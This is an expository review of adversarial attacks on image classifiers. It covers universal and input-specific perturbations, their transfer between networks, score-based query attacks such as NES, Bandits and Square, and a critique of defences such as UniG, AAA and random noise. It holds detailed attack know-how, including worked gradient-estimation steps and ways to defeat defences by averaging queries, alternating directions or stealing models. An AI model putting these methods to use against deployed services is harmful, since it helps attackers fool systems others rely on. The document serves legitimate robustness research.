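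Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared universal and input-specific perturbations in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* by feeding the perturbation to the network without the image. They used the logits, the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

For an image a, a perturbation b and their sum c = a + b, the network gives three logit vectors, L_a, L_b and L_c. The Pearson correlation between two of these vectors is

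r(L_a, L_c) = cov(L_a, L_c) / (σ_a · σ_c),

where cov is the covariance over the classes and σ is the standard deviation of each vector. It runs from −1 to 1. If L_c correlates closely with L_b but hardly at all with L_a, the perturbation mostly determines the output.

Zhang and colleagues first tried this on sums of two photographs. In one example, the logits of the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those of one photograph and 0.19 with those of the other, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". They then tested VGG-19 on 1,000 random pairs. In 445 of these, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. In the other 555 pairs, the sum got a third label, and the two correlations were closer together. The measure is therefore most informative when one input clearly dominates.

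Adding random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range to a photograph hardly changed the output, and the logits with and without the noise had a correlation of 0.91. A universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" could change each pixel by at most about 4% of the range (an ℓ∞ budget of 10), but the logits of the combined image correlated strongly with those of the perturbation alone, and their correlation with those of the photograph was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the photograph, but less completely.

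With PGD perturbations fitted to the photograph, the photograph's logits instead correlated more strongly than the perturbation's with those of the sum, even though the network mislabelled the sum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own, while an input-specific perturbation produces the target's features only in combination with its image. This agrees with the shift test, where moving a fitted perturbation by a few pixels made it ineffective.

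In their words, the images "behave like noise" to a universal perturbation. If so, the attacker's choice of photographs for computing one should matter little. They tested this on eight target classes, using ImageNet and three other collections of photographs. On GoogLeNet, the average targeted success rate was 59.9% with ImageNet photographs and between 58.9% and 60.0% with the others. However, plain white images and random noise worked less well. The attacker seems to need realistic backgrounds for the pattern to overcome, so the comparison with noise should not be taken too literally.

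In a later survey, Zhang and colleagues argue that such small perturbations dominate because deep networks are sensitive to high frequencies, meaning fine detail that changes over a few pixels.

### Dominant perturbations with little to learn from

A universal perturbation can override nearly everything in a photograph even though a new network learns little from it, because a pattern can be very effective on the attacked network without being common in natural images. The correlation describes how one existing network reacts to the perturbation, while the relabelling test depends on how much of the perturbation's content also occurs in clean images of the target class.

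Suppose a network tells birds from other animals using 101 independent clues, each of which is right on 55% of clean images. A majority vote of the clues is right about 84% of the time. An attacker can make the network classify any picture as a bird by amplifying the one clue that works on every background, which raises the total score so much that the rest of the picture hardly matters. A new network trained on such images learns that one clue, which is right on only 55% of clean images. If the attacker instead fits each perturbation to its image, the clues that are easiest to change will vary from image to image. All 101 may then appear in the training set, and the new network can learn them all.

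The numbers in this example are invented, and no experiment has counted the clues in real perturbations. But the example fits the finding that universal perturbations for one target look alike. It also fits the drop in accuracy with larger groups better than the simpler explanation that the new network memorises a few repeated patterns and ignores everything else. Accuracy had already fallen to 34.3% when 16 images shared each perturbation, yet there were probably still thousands of distinct perturbations to memorise, because ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class.

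In the relabelling test, a new network learned from input-specific perturbations to classify clean images with 74.5% accuracy. These perturbations therefore cannot be mere noise, although the correlations could suggest that they are, because each one resembles noise when given to the original network alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation method assumes two independent inputs, and that a perturbation fitted to an image violates this assumption.

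### Transfer between models

Ilyas and colleagues use non-robust features to explain why a perturbation computed on one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar features, so a perturbation that changes these features will affect both. To test this, they computed perturbed images on a ResNet-50, labelled them with their target classes and trained five other architectures on them. Perturbations from the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. They also cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations designed not to transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

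By this reasoning, universal perturbations should transfer less well than input-specific ones, and Park and colleagues found that they do. They computed both kinds on one ResNet-18 and tested them on a second ResNet-18 with different starting weights and on a VGG16. For every target class, the second network assigned input-specific perturbed images to the target more often than universal ones. They counted only images that had fooled the first network, so a lower initial success rate does not explain the difference. Strength may still explain part of it, because input-specific perturbations probably raise the target's score further above the others, making it more likely to stay highest when the network changes.

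Other papers describe universal perturbations as transferring well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called theirs "doubly universal", across images and across networks, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations as effective against multiple inputs and models. Most of the evidence comes from untargeted attacks. The perturbation Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 changed the labels of 53.6% to 73.5% of images on five other networks. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* reports that its perturbations generalise very well across models, based on fooling rates above 30%.

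Park and colleagues measured the targeted success rate instead. Zhang and colleagues measured both rates for a universal perturbation that they computed on VGG-19 with "sea lion" as the target class.

| Network under attack | Untargeted rate | Targeted rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (source) | 92.5% | 75.6% |
| VGG-16 | 83.4% | 44.5% |
| AlexNet | 53.7% | 0.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 0.02% |
| ResNet152 | 35.4% | 0.01% |

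On the three networks from other families, the perturbation still causes many errors, but almost none of them are "sea lion" predictions. The pattern disrupts these networks without containing what they recognise as a sea lion. On VGG-16, which has a similar design to VGG-19, the perturbation produces the target class on nearly half the images. A perturbation computed on VGG-16 transfers less well to VGG-19, where it produced the target class on 13.7% of images.

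The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes targeted transfer as much harder and notes that papers on universal perturbations rarely discuss it. It also gives the rule of thumb that a perturbation with a higher fooling rate on its source network transfers better, though its own figures include exceptions. With VGG-19 as the source, the 2017 algorithm fooled VGG-19 on 77.8% of images and ResNet152 on 58.0%. A 2020 method designed for transfer reached 94.0% on VGG-19 but only 36.4% on ResNet152.

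High untargeted rates for universal perturbations therefore do not contradict Park and colleagues. The rates also do not show which kind transfers better in untargeted attacks, because these comparisons include only universal perturbations. In the one direct comparison mentioned earlier, from *Regional Homogeneity*, a universal perturbation did better, but its structure was designed for defended networks.

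Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "transfer". *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) studies attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It uses "transfer" to mean success on new inputs as well as on new models, kinds of data and tasks. An input-specific perturbation is designed to work on only one input, so universal perturbations have a clear advantage under this definition. Park and colleagues measured only transfer to new models.

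A conflict remains with *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), which is based on the observation that more universal perturbations tend to transfer better in targeted attacks. Its method fits a perturbation to a single image but also requires it to work on random crops of that image, and it reports high targeted success rates on other networks. Such a perturbation depends less on the exact arrangement of pixels but can still use features specific to its image. Transfer might therefore be best somewhere between plain PGD on one image and a fully universal perturbation. Park and colleagues did not test this possibility, because they compared transfer only at these two extremes and used their interpolation by group size to measure learning from relabelled images.

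## Unifying gradients: a defence that shows attackers a shared direction

Wu and colleagues' gradient unification (UniG) protects models behind an online service from score-based query attacks. These attacks infer a damaging direction from how the scores change between queries. UniG alters the scores slightly so that attackers infer a similar direction for every image.

Queries take time and often cost the attacker money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) mentions a commercial image filter that charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400. A defence can therefore be useful even if it only increases the number of queries an attack needs.

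### Inferring a gradient from pairs of queries

Most of these attacks are designed to lower the margin, which is the score of the image's original class minus the highest score of any other class. The model's prediction changes when the margin falls below zero.

An attacker can use the finite-difference method to find a direction that lowers the margin. The attacker picks a direction u, queries the model at x + σu and x − σu for a small distance σ, and divides the difference between the two margins by 2σ. The result is approximately the inner product of u with the gradient of the margin.

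Suppose an image has two pixel values, a margin of 0.40 and a gradient of (−2, 1) that the attacker does not know. With u = (1, 1) and σ = 0.01, the two queries return margins of 0.39 and 0.41. The slope along u is (0.39 − 0.41)/0.02 = −1, and multiplying u by this slope gives a first estimate of the gradient, (−1, −1). Its sign is right for the first pixel but wrong for the second. Two more queries with u = (1, −1) return 0.37 and 0.43, which gives a slope of −3 and an estimate of (−3, 3). The average of the two estimates is (−2, 1), the true gradient. The attacker can now reduce the margin by raising the first pixel and lowering the second.

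Recovering the whole gradient this way takes at least one direction per input value. Inception v3 has 268,203 input values, so Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) calculate in *Prior Convictions* that estimating each entry of one gradient separately would take 268,204 queries.

The NES (natural evolution strategies) attack uses a rough estimate of the gradient. It draws a limited number of random directions, queries the model on both sides of the image along each one, and averages the results. The attacker then takes a PGD step using the sign of the estimate and repeats the process from the new image. Ilyas and colleagues used NES for targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 13/255. It succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries.

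A rough estimate is enough because the attacker only needs a step that has a fairly large inner product with the true gradient. One test in *Prior Convictions* gave the attacker the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's entries and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were correct. A single step with these signs made the network misclassify more than 60% of the images, again with a budget of about 13/255.

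The same paper introduces Bandits, an attack that needs fewer queries because it uses what the attacker already knows about the gradient. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a normalised inner product of about 0.9, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. Bandits therefore estimates the gradient over coarse tiles of the image and carries the estimate from step to step. At each step it shifts the estimate slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, tests each version with one query, and moves the estimate towards the more damaging version. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, Bandits failed on 4.6% of images and NES on 22.2%. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits needed an average of 703 queries and NES 1,735.

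Finite differences are sensitive to small errors in the scores. In the example, the first two margins differ by 0.02. If the service added a random error of up to ±0.01 to each, the attacker could compute a slope anywhere between −2 and 0. Many defences add random noise for this reason. However, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, point out that an attacker can average over the noise or make more queries.

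### Searching without a gradient

The attack in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it works as follows.

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of each stripe randomly set to +ε or −ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the perturbation in each colour channel to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
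3. Query the model. Keep the change if the margin is lower than before, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat from step 2 with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

If the current margin is 0.40, the attacker keeps a square that lowers it to 0.37 and discards one that raises it to 0.42. Each attempt takes one query, and the attacker only needs to know whether the margin went up or down. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

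Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square on undefended ImageNet networks with a budget of about 13/255. It fooled ResNet-50 on every image, with an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. On VGG-16 the median was 1, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. SignHunter, an attack that estimates only the signs of the gradient, needed an average of 129 queries on ResNet-50.

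All these attacks produce input-specific perturbations, since they start afresh for each image and choose every change by that image's scores.

### Small changes to the scores, large changes to the gradient

Wu and colleagues observe that a user wants the scores for one image, while an attacker wants to know how the scores change between queries. In the two-pixel example, suppose the service swapped the first two margins and returned 0.41 and 0.39. Each would be wrong by only 0.02, which few users would notice, but the attacker would compute a slope of +1 instead of −1 and step the wrong way along u.

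A defender who can do this has to choose which direction the attacker will infer from the scores. The defence by Javeri and colleagues points the attacker as far from the true gradient as possible by minimising the inner product between the true gradient and the one the scores reveal, while limiting the total change to the class probabilities. UniG instead tries to reveal the same gradient for every image, on the premise that a universal perturbation does less damage than one fitted to a single image.

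Let M(x) be the original scores, M̂(x) the scores the service returns and Ĝ(x) the input gradient of the defended model. For a series of images x₁, x₂ and so on, the aim is to

minimise Σᵢ ‖Ĝ(xᵢ) − Ĝ(xᵢ₊₁)‖² subject to ‖M̂(x) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The sum compares each image's gradient with the next image's and is zero only if all the gradients are identical. It has no term for how much damage the shared direction does, so its value doesn't show whether that direction is weak or strong.

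Solving this problem directly would require retraining the network's millions of weights. It would also require differentiating the input gradients, and so computing second derivatives through every layer. UniG avoids both by leaving the weights unchanged and acting on the output of the last hidden layer, a vector of features f that the final linear layer turns into class scores. It unifies the gradients of the loss with respect to these features instead of the pixels, so the calculation involves only the final layer.

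This greatly reduces the computation needed to solve the problem, but it also changes the problem. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the feature gradient multiplied by the transpose of J(x), the Jacobian of the features with respect to the pixels. J(x) differs between images, so two images can have the same feature gradient but different input gradients.

### One batch, step by step

UniG processes a batch of images together. It uses a matrix A with one row for each image and one column for each feature, and multiplies every image's features by its row, entry by entry. If an entry of A is 1.5, a small change in that feature has 1.5 times its usual effect. The same multiplication therefore applies to the feature gradient g:

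f̂ᵢ = Aᵢ ∘ fᵢ and ĝᵢ = Aᵢ ∘ gᵢ,

where ∘ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. If every entry of A is 1, nothing changes.

For each new batch, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Compute the features and the ordinary scores of every image. Take the predicted class as the label, because the service does not know the true one.
2. Draw the entries of A at random from a normal distribution with mean 1 and spread 0.5.
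3. Multiply the features by A, compute the cross-entropy loss and find its gradient with respect to the features.
4. Normalise the gradients and add up the squared differences between each image's gradient and the next one's.
5. Move A one step of size α in the direction that reduces this sum.
6. Clip every entry of A to lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.
7. Multiply the features by the new A and return the resulting scores.

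Wu and colleagues used δ = 0.5 and α = 10 on CIFAR-10, and δ = 0.1 and α = 1 on ImageNet. They found that one step reduced the sum enough, so the algorithm does not need to repeat steps 3 to 6.

Suppose a batch has two images with feature gradients (1, 2) and (2, 1), and δ is 0.5. If the first image's row of A is (1.5, 0.75) and the second's is (0.75, 1.5), both gradients become (1.5, 1.5). All four entries of A are within 0.5 of 1, as the algorithm requires.

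A single step may not find this solution. If every entry of A starts at 1 and we leave out the normalisation, the sum of squared differences is 2. A step of size 10 pushes all four entries beyond their limits, and clipping brings them back to (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The gradients become (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5), which are closer but still not equal, and the sum falls to 0.5.

UniG cannot make two entries with opposite signs equal, because every entry of A is positive. With δ = 0.5, entries of 1 and −1 can get no closer than 0.5 and −0.5. Entries with the same sign can become equal only if the larger in magnitude is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the smaller. This factor is 3 with the CIFAR-10 setting but only about 1.22 with the ImageNet setting.

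The limits on A also restrict how far it can turn a feature gradient. For a fixed A, the largest possible angle between g and A ∘ g has a sine of δ, which gives 30° for δ = 0.5 and about 6° for δ = 0.1. UniG cannot make the feature gradients of two ImageNet images parallel unless they are already within about 12° of each other.

The normalisation in step 4 makes a small sum harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues use min-max normalisation, which rescales values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If the algorithm normalises each gradient separately, (1, 2) and (10, 20) both become (0, 1), which is sensible because they point the same way. But (−2, −1) also becomes (0, 1), although it points almost the opposite way from (1, 2). The sum can therefore be zero for gradients that would lead an attacker in very different directions.

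The random draw in step 2 also affects the result. If the spread of 0.5 is a standard deviation, about 84% of the entries start outside the 0.9 to 1.1 range that the ImageNet setting allows. Clipping after the step sets such an entry to 0.9 if it is below the range and to 1.1 if it is above. Two queries with the same image can therefore get different rows of A and slightly different scores.

Changing features by up to 50% leaves the predictions intact because each class score is a weighted sum of many features, and the increases and decreases partly cancel. If 512 features contributed equally to a score and A independently raised or lowered each by 50%, the score would typically change by only about 2%.

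### Accuracy under five attacks

Wu and colleagues tested UniG on an ordinarily trained PreResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and an ordinarily trained WideResNet-50-2 for ImageNet. They attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, with a budget of 4/255. They used NES, Bandits, Square, SignHunter and SimBA. SimBA tries one direction at a time from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and keeps those that help the attack.

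The first table compares UniG with several other defences by their accuracy on CIFAR-10 after up to 2,500 queries per image. Adversarial training is represented by the most robust model from RobustBench, a public ranking. Random noise defence (RND) adds noise to inputs or outputs, and DENT adjusts the network's own parameters to each batch at test time.

| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | Adversarial training | RND | DENT | UniG |
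|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.26% | 87.35% | 91.14% | 94.25% | 94.26% |
| Square | 0.46% | 67.34% | 51.22% | 57.71% | 77.80% |
| SimBA | 0.45% | 71.36% | 63.07% | 54.00% | 86.42% |
| SignHunter | 0.26% | 64.43% | 51.95% | 46.18% | 68.81% |
| NES | 10.06% | 79.49% | 69.27% | 67.80% | 67.88% |
| Bandits | 25.92% | 74.33% | 58.27% | 69.75% | 75.86% |

UniG did best under four of the five attacks without reducing accuracy on clean images. Under Square it kept 77.80% accuracy, about ten points more than adversarial training, while the undefended network's accuracy fell to almost zero. Under NES, UniG was ahead of adversarial training after 100 queries, with 89.55% against 85.30%, but it ended nearly 12 points behind as the attacker gathered more information.

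Part of UniG's advantage over adversarial training comes from its higher clean accuracy. Under SignHunter, both defences kept about the same share of their initial accuracy, 73% for UniG and 74% for adversarial training. Under Bandits, UniG kept 80% and adversarial training 85%. UniG was still more accurate under both attacks, mainly because its initial accuracy was higher. Under Square and SimBA, it also kept a larger share of its initial accuracy than adversarial training did.

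On ImageNet the results were more mixed.

| ImageNet | Undefended | Adversarial training | RND | DENT | UniG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.47% | 68.41% | 77.14% | 78.60% | 78.47% |
| Square | 6.70% | 51.92% | 48.44% | 63.47% | 52.88% |
| SimBA | 6.28% | 51.92% | 65.25% | 77.16% | 77.44% |
| SignHunter | 11.77% | 56.10% | 54.77% | 59.74% | 45.51% |
| NES | 59.64% | 65.67% | 72.51% | 74.67% | 71.40% |
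| Bandits | 35.23% | 61.64% | 67.42% | 74.25% | 72.65% |

DENT did better than UniG under every attack except SimBA. Under SignHunter, UniG did worse than all three other defences, with an accuracy of 45.51% compared with 56.10% for adversarial training. UniG gave little protection even against short SignHunter attacks, since accuracy after 100 queries was 57.28% with UniG and 51.00% without a defence. Under Square, UniG's accuracy was only one percentage point higher than that of adversarial training, although its clean accuracy was ten points higher.

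The high figures under NES on ImageNet are weak evidence for any of the defences, because the attack hardly worked even on the undefended network. *Prior Convictions* tested NES with four times as many queries and a perturbation budget more than three times as large, and the attack still failed on about a fifth of the images.

Wu and colleagues also tried other versions of Square. With an ℓ2 budget, UniG kept 80.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.13% for adversarial training, but on ImageNet the two were nearly equal, at 40.41% and 39.61%. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, UniG did slightly worse than adversarial training under both norms.

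Combining the two defences worked better than either alone in most of these tests. Adding UniG to the adversarially trained networks raised accuracy under Square from 67.34% to 84.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.92% to 63.71% on ImageNet. The combination also removed UniG's two clear losses, raising accuracy to 86.49% under NES on CIFAR-10 and to 64.94% under SignHunter on ImageNet. The exception was Bandits on CIFAR-10, where adding UniG lowered accuracy slightly after 2,500 queries and by more than eight points after 100. The combination also has the lower clean accuracy of adversarial training.

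Adversarial training protects against more kinds of attacker than UniG does. It changes the weights, which makes the model harder to fool even for an attacker who has them. UniG leaves the weights unchanged, and an attacker who has them can leave out A.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much each defence changes the scores on clean images, using the ℓ2 distance from the undefended network's logits. On ImageNet the distance was 2.75 for UniG, 13.73 for RND, 49.23 for adversarial training and 98.73 for DENT. They regard a small distance as a benefit to users, who may rely on the scores as well as the label. The comparison is fair for defences added to the same network, but less so for adversarial training, because a network with different weights naturally gives different scores, which are not necessarily less useful.

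The UniG paper gives two pieces of evidence that the defence works as intended. The perturbations an attack found for several images in one batch look the same on the defended network but differ on the undefended one, and the margin hardly falls during a Square attack on the defended network. Neither result shows whether the shared direction is weak or whether the scores merely hide a better one.

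### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who suspects a defence may change tactics. In an earlier version of their paper, Wu and colleagues argued that this would be difficult in practice because the attacker would first need queries to find out which defence the service uses. The only adaptive attack they could think of was to force the perturbations to differ between images, which they expected to require many more queries.

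The revised paper includes two kinds of adaptive attack. One is model stealing, in which the attacker queries the service with many images, trains a substitute network to imitate its answers and computes perturbations on the substitute. The other tunes the attack's settings to the defence. With NES, for example, an attacker could increase the distance between the two queries in a pair, so that small changes to the scores matter less.

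Wu and colleagues report that UniG protected the network better than RND and DENT did against both. Model stealing is a particularly relevant test because UniG keeps its scores close to the original ones, which helps users but also gives an attacker nearly accurate scores for training a substitute model. Stealing a model usually takes more queries than attacking one image directly. However, *Prior Convictions* points out that the attacker trains the substitute only once, so the average number of queries per image falls as the attacker targets more images.

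Unifying gradients did better than two other defences in these tests, but a stronger adaptive attack may still exist. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found such an attack on AAA, another defence that alters the scores to mislead attackers. Their attack tries to lower the margin until it stops making progress, then tries to raise it, and keeps alternating. This simple change reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%.

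### Batches, single images and cost

UniG compares each image with others in its batch, so how well it works depends on the batch size. Wu and colleagues found that larger batches gave better protection, but they still considered the protection quite good with 32 images. In a real service, a batch might contain whatever queries arrived together, so the scores a user receives would depend slightly on other people's images.

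If the batch contains only one image, there is nothing to compare it with, and the sum in step 4 is empty. Wu and colleagues therefore add a few training images to the batch and suggest that five are enough. The service would have to keep some training images, but it could store their features and avoid processing them again for every query, because the network's weights never change.

UniG adds only about 2% to the computation needed to classify a CIFAR-10 image, raising it from 0.54 billion multiply-and-add operations to 0.55 billion. DENT needs 7.78 billion, about 14 times as many as the undefended network, because it adjusts parameters throughout the network. The entries of A also increase the number of parameters by 0.26 million, from 11.17 million to 11.43 million. Since PreResNet18 has 512 features in its last hidden layer, the size of A implies a batch of about 500 images, far more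 than the 32 at which Wu and colleagues still found the protection quite good.

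## Does uniformity weaken the attack or only hide the gradient?

Wu and colleagues observe that universal perturbations do less damage to ordinary networks than perturbations fitted to each image, and infer that attackers will do less damage if they see the same gradient for every image. The observation is correct, but the inference ignores the reason for it. On an ordinary network, the gradients differ from image to image, so a shared perturbation can't match them all. If the gradients were the same, the shared perturbation would be as strong as the fitted ones.

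In the earlier example, the gradients were (3, 4), (3, −4) and (5, 0). With a small ℓ2 budget of ε, fitted perturbations raised the average loss by 5ε and the universal one raised it by 3.67ε. If a defender altered the network until all three gradients really were (5, 0), the universal perturbation would also raise the average loss by 5ε, and the fitted ones would be as strong as before. To weaken the fitted attack, the defender would have to shorten the gradients. With gradients of length 1, fitted perturbations would raise the loss by only ε, whether or not the gradients pointed the same way.

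A batch of near-copies of one photograph illustrates the same point about UniG. Their gradients already share a direction before UniG is applied, and that direction is fitted to the photograph. Wu and colleagues do not describe testing UniG on such a batch, though an attacker could easily send one.

UniG can therefore protect a network only if the direction an attacker infers from the scores differs from the one that would fool the network. Wu and colleagues argue that it does, because an attacker needs the differences between images' gradients to fit a perturbation, and unifying the gradients removes them, leaving "a twisted and less informative attack direction". As evidence, they plot the last-layer features of attacked images, which still form groups that are easy to classify on the defended network. Like the margin that hardly falls during an attack, this result concerns only the perturbations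 that the attack found, and a much stronger one could exist for the same image.

### The damaging perturbations probably remain

On CIFAR-10, UniG changes a clean image's ten scores by 1.09 in ℓ2 norm, or roughly 0.34 per score. Suppose a picture of a dog, with a perturbation computed on the undefended network, scores 12 for "cat" and 6 for "dog". Changes of about 0.34 cannot make "dog" the highest score again. PGD with full access keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it often ends with a wide gap like this one. If UniG changes the scores of perturbed images as little as those of clean ones, most of these perturbations should still work.

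The tests on adversarially trained networks also suggest this. SignHunter reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network to 78.28% after 100 queries and 64.43% after 2,500. With UniG added, accuracy was 83.87% after both 100 and 2,500 queries. Unless UniG moved the decision boundaries a long way, most of the perturbations that SignHunter found without UniG still fool the network, but the attack no longer finds them. Some may have stopped working, because SignHunter stops once the label changes. Its perturbed images can therefore lie so close to the boundary that a small change in the scores restores the right label.

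Wu and colleagues mention an extreme defence that works entirely by hiding the scores, in which a service returns 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all others. Score-based attacks would then get no more information than label-only attacks do, and accuracy under attack would rise considerably, although the decision boundaries would not move. They reject this defence because users would lose the scores, but it shows that accuracy under score-based attacks can rise without any perturbation becoming weaker.

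### Random changes between queries

If A stayed fixed, UniG would hide very little of the gradient. The feature gradient it reveals would be within about 6° of the true one on ImageNet and within 30° on CIFAR-10, so a step along it in feature space would keep more than 99% of the true gradient's first-order effect on ImageNet and at least 87% on CIFAR-10. The angle may grow when the gradient passes back through the network to the pixels. Even so, a 6° difference is unlikely to explain why accuracy under Square rises from 6.70% to 52.88%.

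But the algorithm draws a new random A for every query, which seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' description of their method as working "without output randomness". The gradient step that follows might overwrite the draw if it pushes every entry to the same limit each time. Otherwise, UniG is partly a random noise defence.

Noise of this size could seriously disrupt an attack. If the whole change of 0.34 per score on CIFAR-10 were random and independent, an attacker comparing the margins from two queries, which involve four scores, would face a typical error of about 0.69. If a new square in Square Attack truly lowered the margin by 0.2, the attacker would see the margin rise in about 39% of cases and discard the square. The noise would also often make bad squares look good. If the attacker stores the lowest margin seen so far, one reading that is low by chance may stay below the readings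 from later improvements, so the attack stalls and the margin hardly falls.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, found that even a small amount of random noise in the input neutralised most query attacks. They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and report almost no loss of accuracy or speed. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the version that Wu and colleagues used for comparison. The service adds random noise of size ν to each input, while the attacker tests changes of size μ. For attacks that estimate gradients, their bound on the expected number of queries grows in proportion to

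(ν/μ + 0.71)².

Noise as large as the attacker's own changes raises this bound on the number of queries to about six times its value without noise, and noise twice that size raises it to about fifteen times. Fu and colleagues object that this is an upper bound. It limits how many queries the attacker could need, but a defender wants to know the minimum.

An attacker can respond by testing larger changes. When the noise and the changes both had a size of 0.01, NES almost never failed. Qin and colleagues warn that earlier work overestimated how well small noise defends because it ignored attackers who use larger changes. But larger changes also make the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate. On ImageNet, raising the size of the changes, μ, from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for Bandits.

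The attacker can also send each query several times and average the scores. In the example with a typical error of 0.69, sending each query 25 times and averaging reduces the error to about 0.14, and the attacker misjudges the square in only 7% of cases. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect against their defence. Wu and colleagues do not report a test of averaging against UniG.

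Noise may also account for part of the benefit of combining UniG with adversarial training. UniG raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under Square by 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues report gains of up to 23.1% under the same attack from adding random noise to adversarially trained networks, which shows that a gain of this size is possible without unification. The networks and settings may differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the two defences.

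Some evidence suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, UniG changed the scores less than the random noise defence did (1.09 against 1.53) but kept far more accuracy under the Square attack (77.80% against 51.22%). On ImageNet, UniG changed the scores a fifth as much as random noise did and performed slightly better under Square. Either unification itself helps, or noise in the features protects a network more efficiently than noise in the pixels.

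A run with the random matrix but without the unification step would help decide between these two explanations. If accuracy under attack stayed the same, unification would be unnecessary. The UniG paper describes no such run. Wu and colleagues varied the step size, the number of steps and the limit δ on the entries of A, and found that robustness stayed stable as δ changed. Neither explanation easily accounts for this, since a larger δ allows both more uniform gradients and more noise.

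### The rest of the batch

Larger batches gave better protection, which is the best evidence that UniG does more than add independent noise. If each image simply had its own random row of A, the number of other images in the batch would not matter.

However, unification does not obviously predict the effect of batch size either. The sum that UniG reduces compares each image only with the next one in the batch. Leaving out the normalisation, the gradient step for image i is proportional to

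gᵢ ∘ (2ĝᵢ − ĝᵢ₋₁ − ĝᵢ₊₁).

Here g is an image's original feature gradient and ĝ is the altered one. The step moves ĝᵢ towards the gradients of the two neighbouring images, and the formula uses no other images. In a batch of 32, thirty images already have two neighbours, so increasing the batch size from 32 to 500 should make little difference after a single step. The normalisation could explain the improvement if it uses the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, because an image's scores would then depend on every other image.

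This dependence could itself confuse an attacker. If a researcher attacks 500 images at once, as is common in such tests, each new query changes all 500, so the rows of A may shift even for an image whose own pixels hardly changed. To the attacker, these shifts are more noise. Keeping the other images fixed while attacking one would separate the two effects. It would also be closer to a service that fills its batches with a few stored training images.

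### Scores that point the wrong way

Some defences leave every label unchanged by design, so any protection they give must come from hiding. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), which three of UniG's four authors wrote with three other researchers, introduced one of them, the AAA defence mentioned earlier. It changes only the margin that the service displays. In the simpler version, AAA-linear, a true margin m becomes

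2⌊m/τ⌋τ + τ − m,

where ⌊m/τ⌋ is m/τ rounded down to a whole number. With the usual setting of τ = 6, a true margin of 4 appears as 2 and a true margin of 3 appears as 3. An attacker who finds a useful change therefore sees the margin rise and discards it. The other version, AAA-sine, uses a wave that rises in some places and falls in others.

Fu and colleagues tested both versions with four forms of Square Attack. The reversing form is the alternating attack described earlier. The exploring form accepts a worse result with a fixed probability, and the annealing form lowers that probability over time. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly with no attack or defence. Each attack had an ℓ∞ budget of about 13/255 and up to 2,500 queries per picture. DLD (Dashed Line Defense) is Fu and colleagues' own method.

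| Form of Square Attack | Undefended | Random noise (0.02) | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Exploring | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Under the standard attack, AAA-linear raised accuracy from 1.6% to 73.4% without removing any adversarial perturbations. When the attacker alternated directions, its accuracy fell to 22.2%. UniG's gains on ImageNet are smaller than AAA-linear's gain under the standard attack, so they are not evidence that UniG weakens any perturbation.

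Random noise held up better, with accuracy at around 53% to 56% under all four forms of the attack. But none of the four averages repeated queries, which is the natural way for an attacker to counter noise. The noise also reduced accuracy to 95.8% before any attack.

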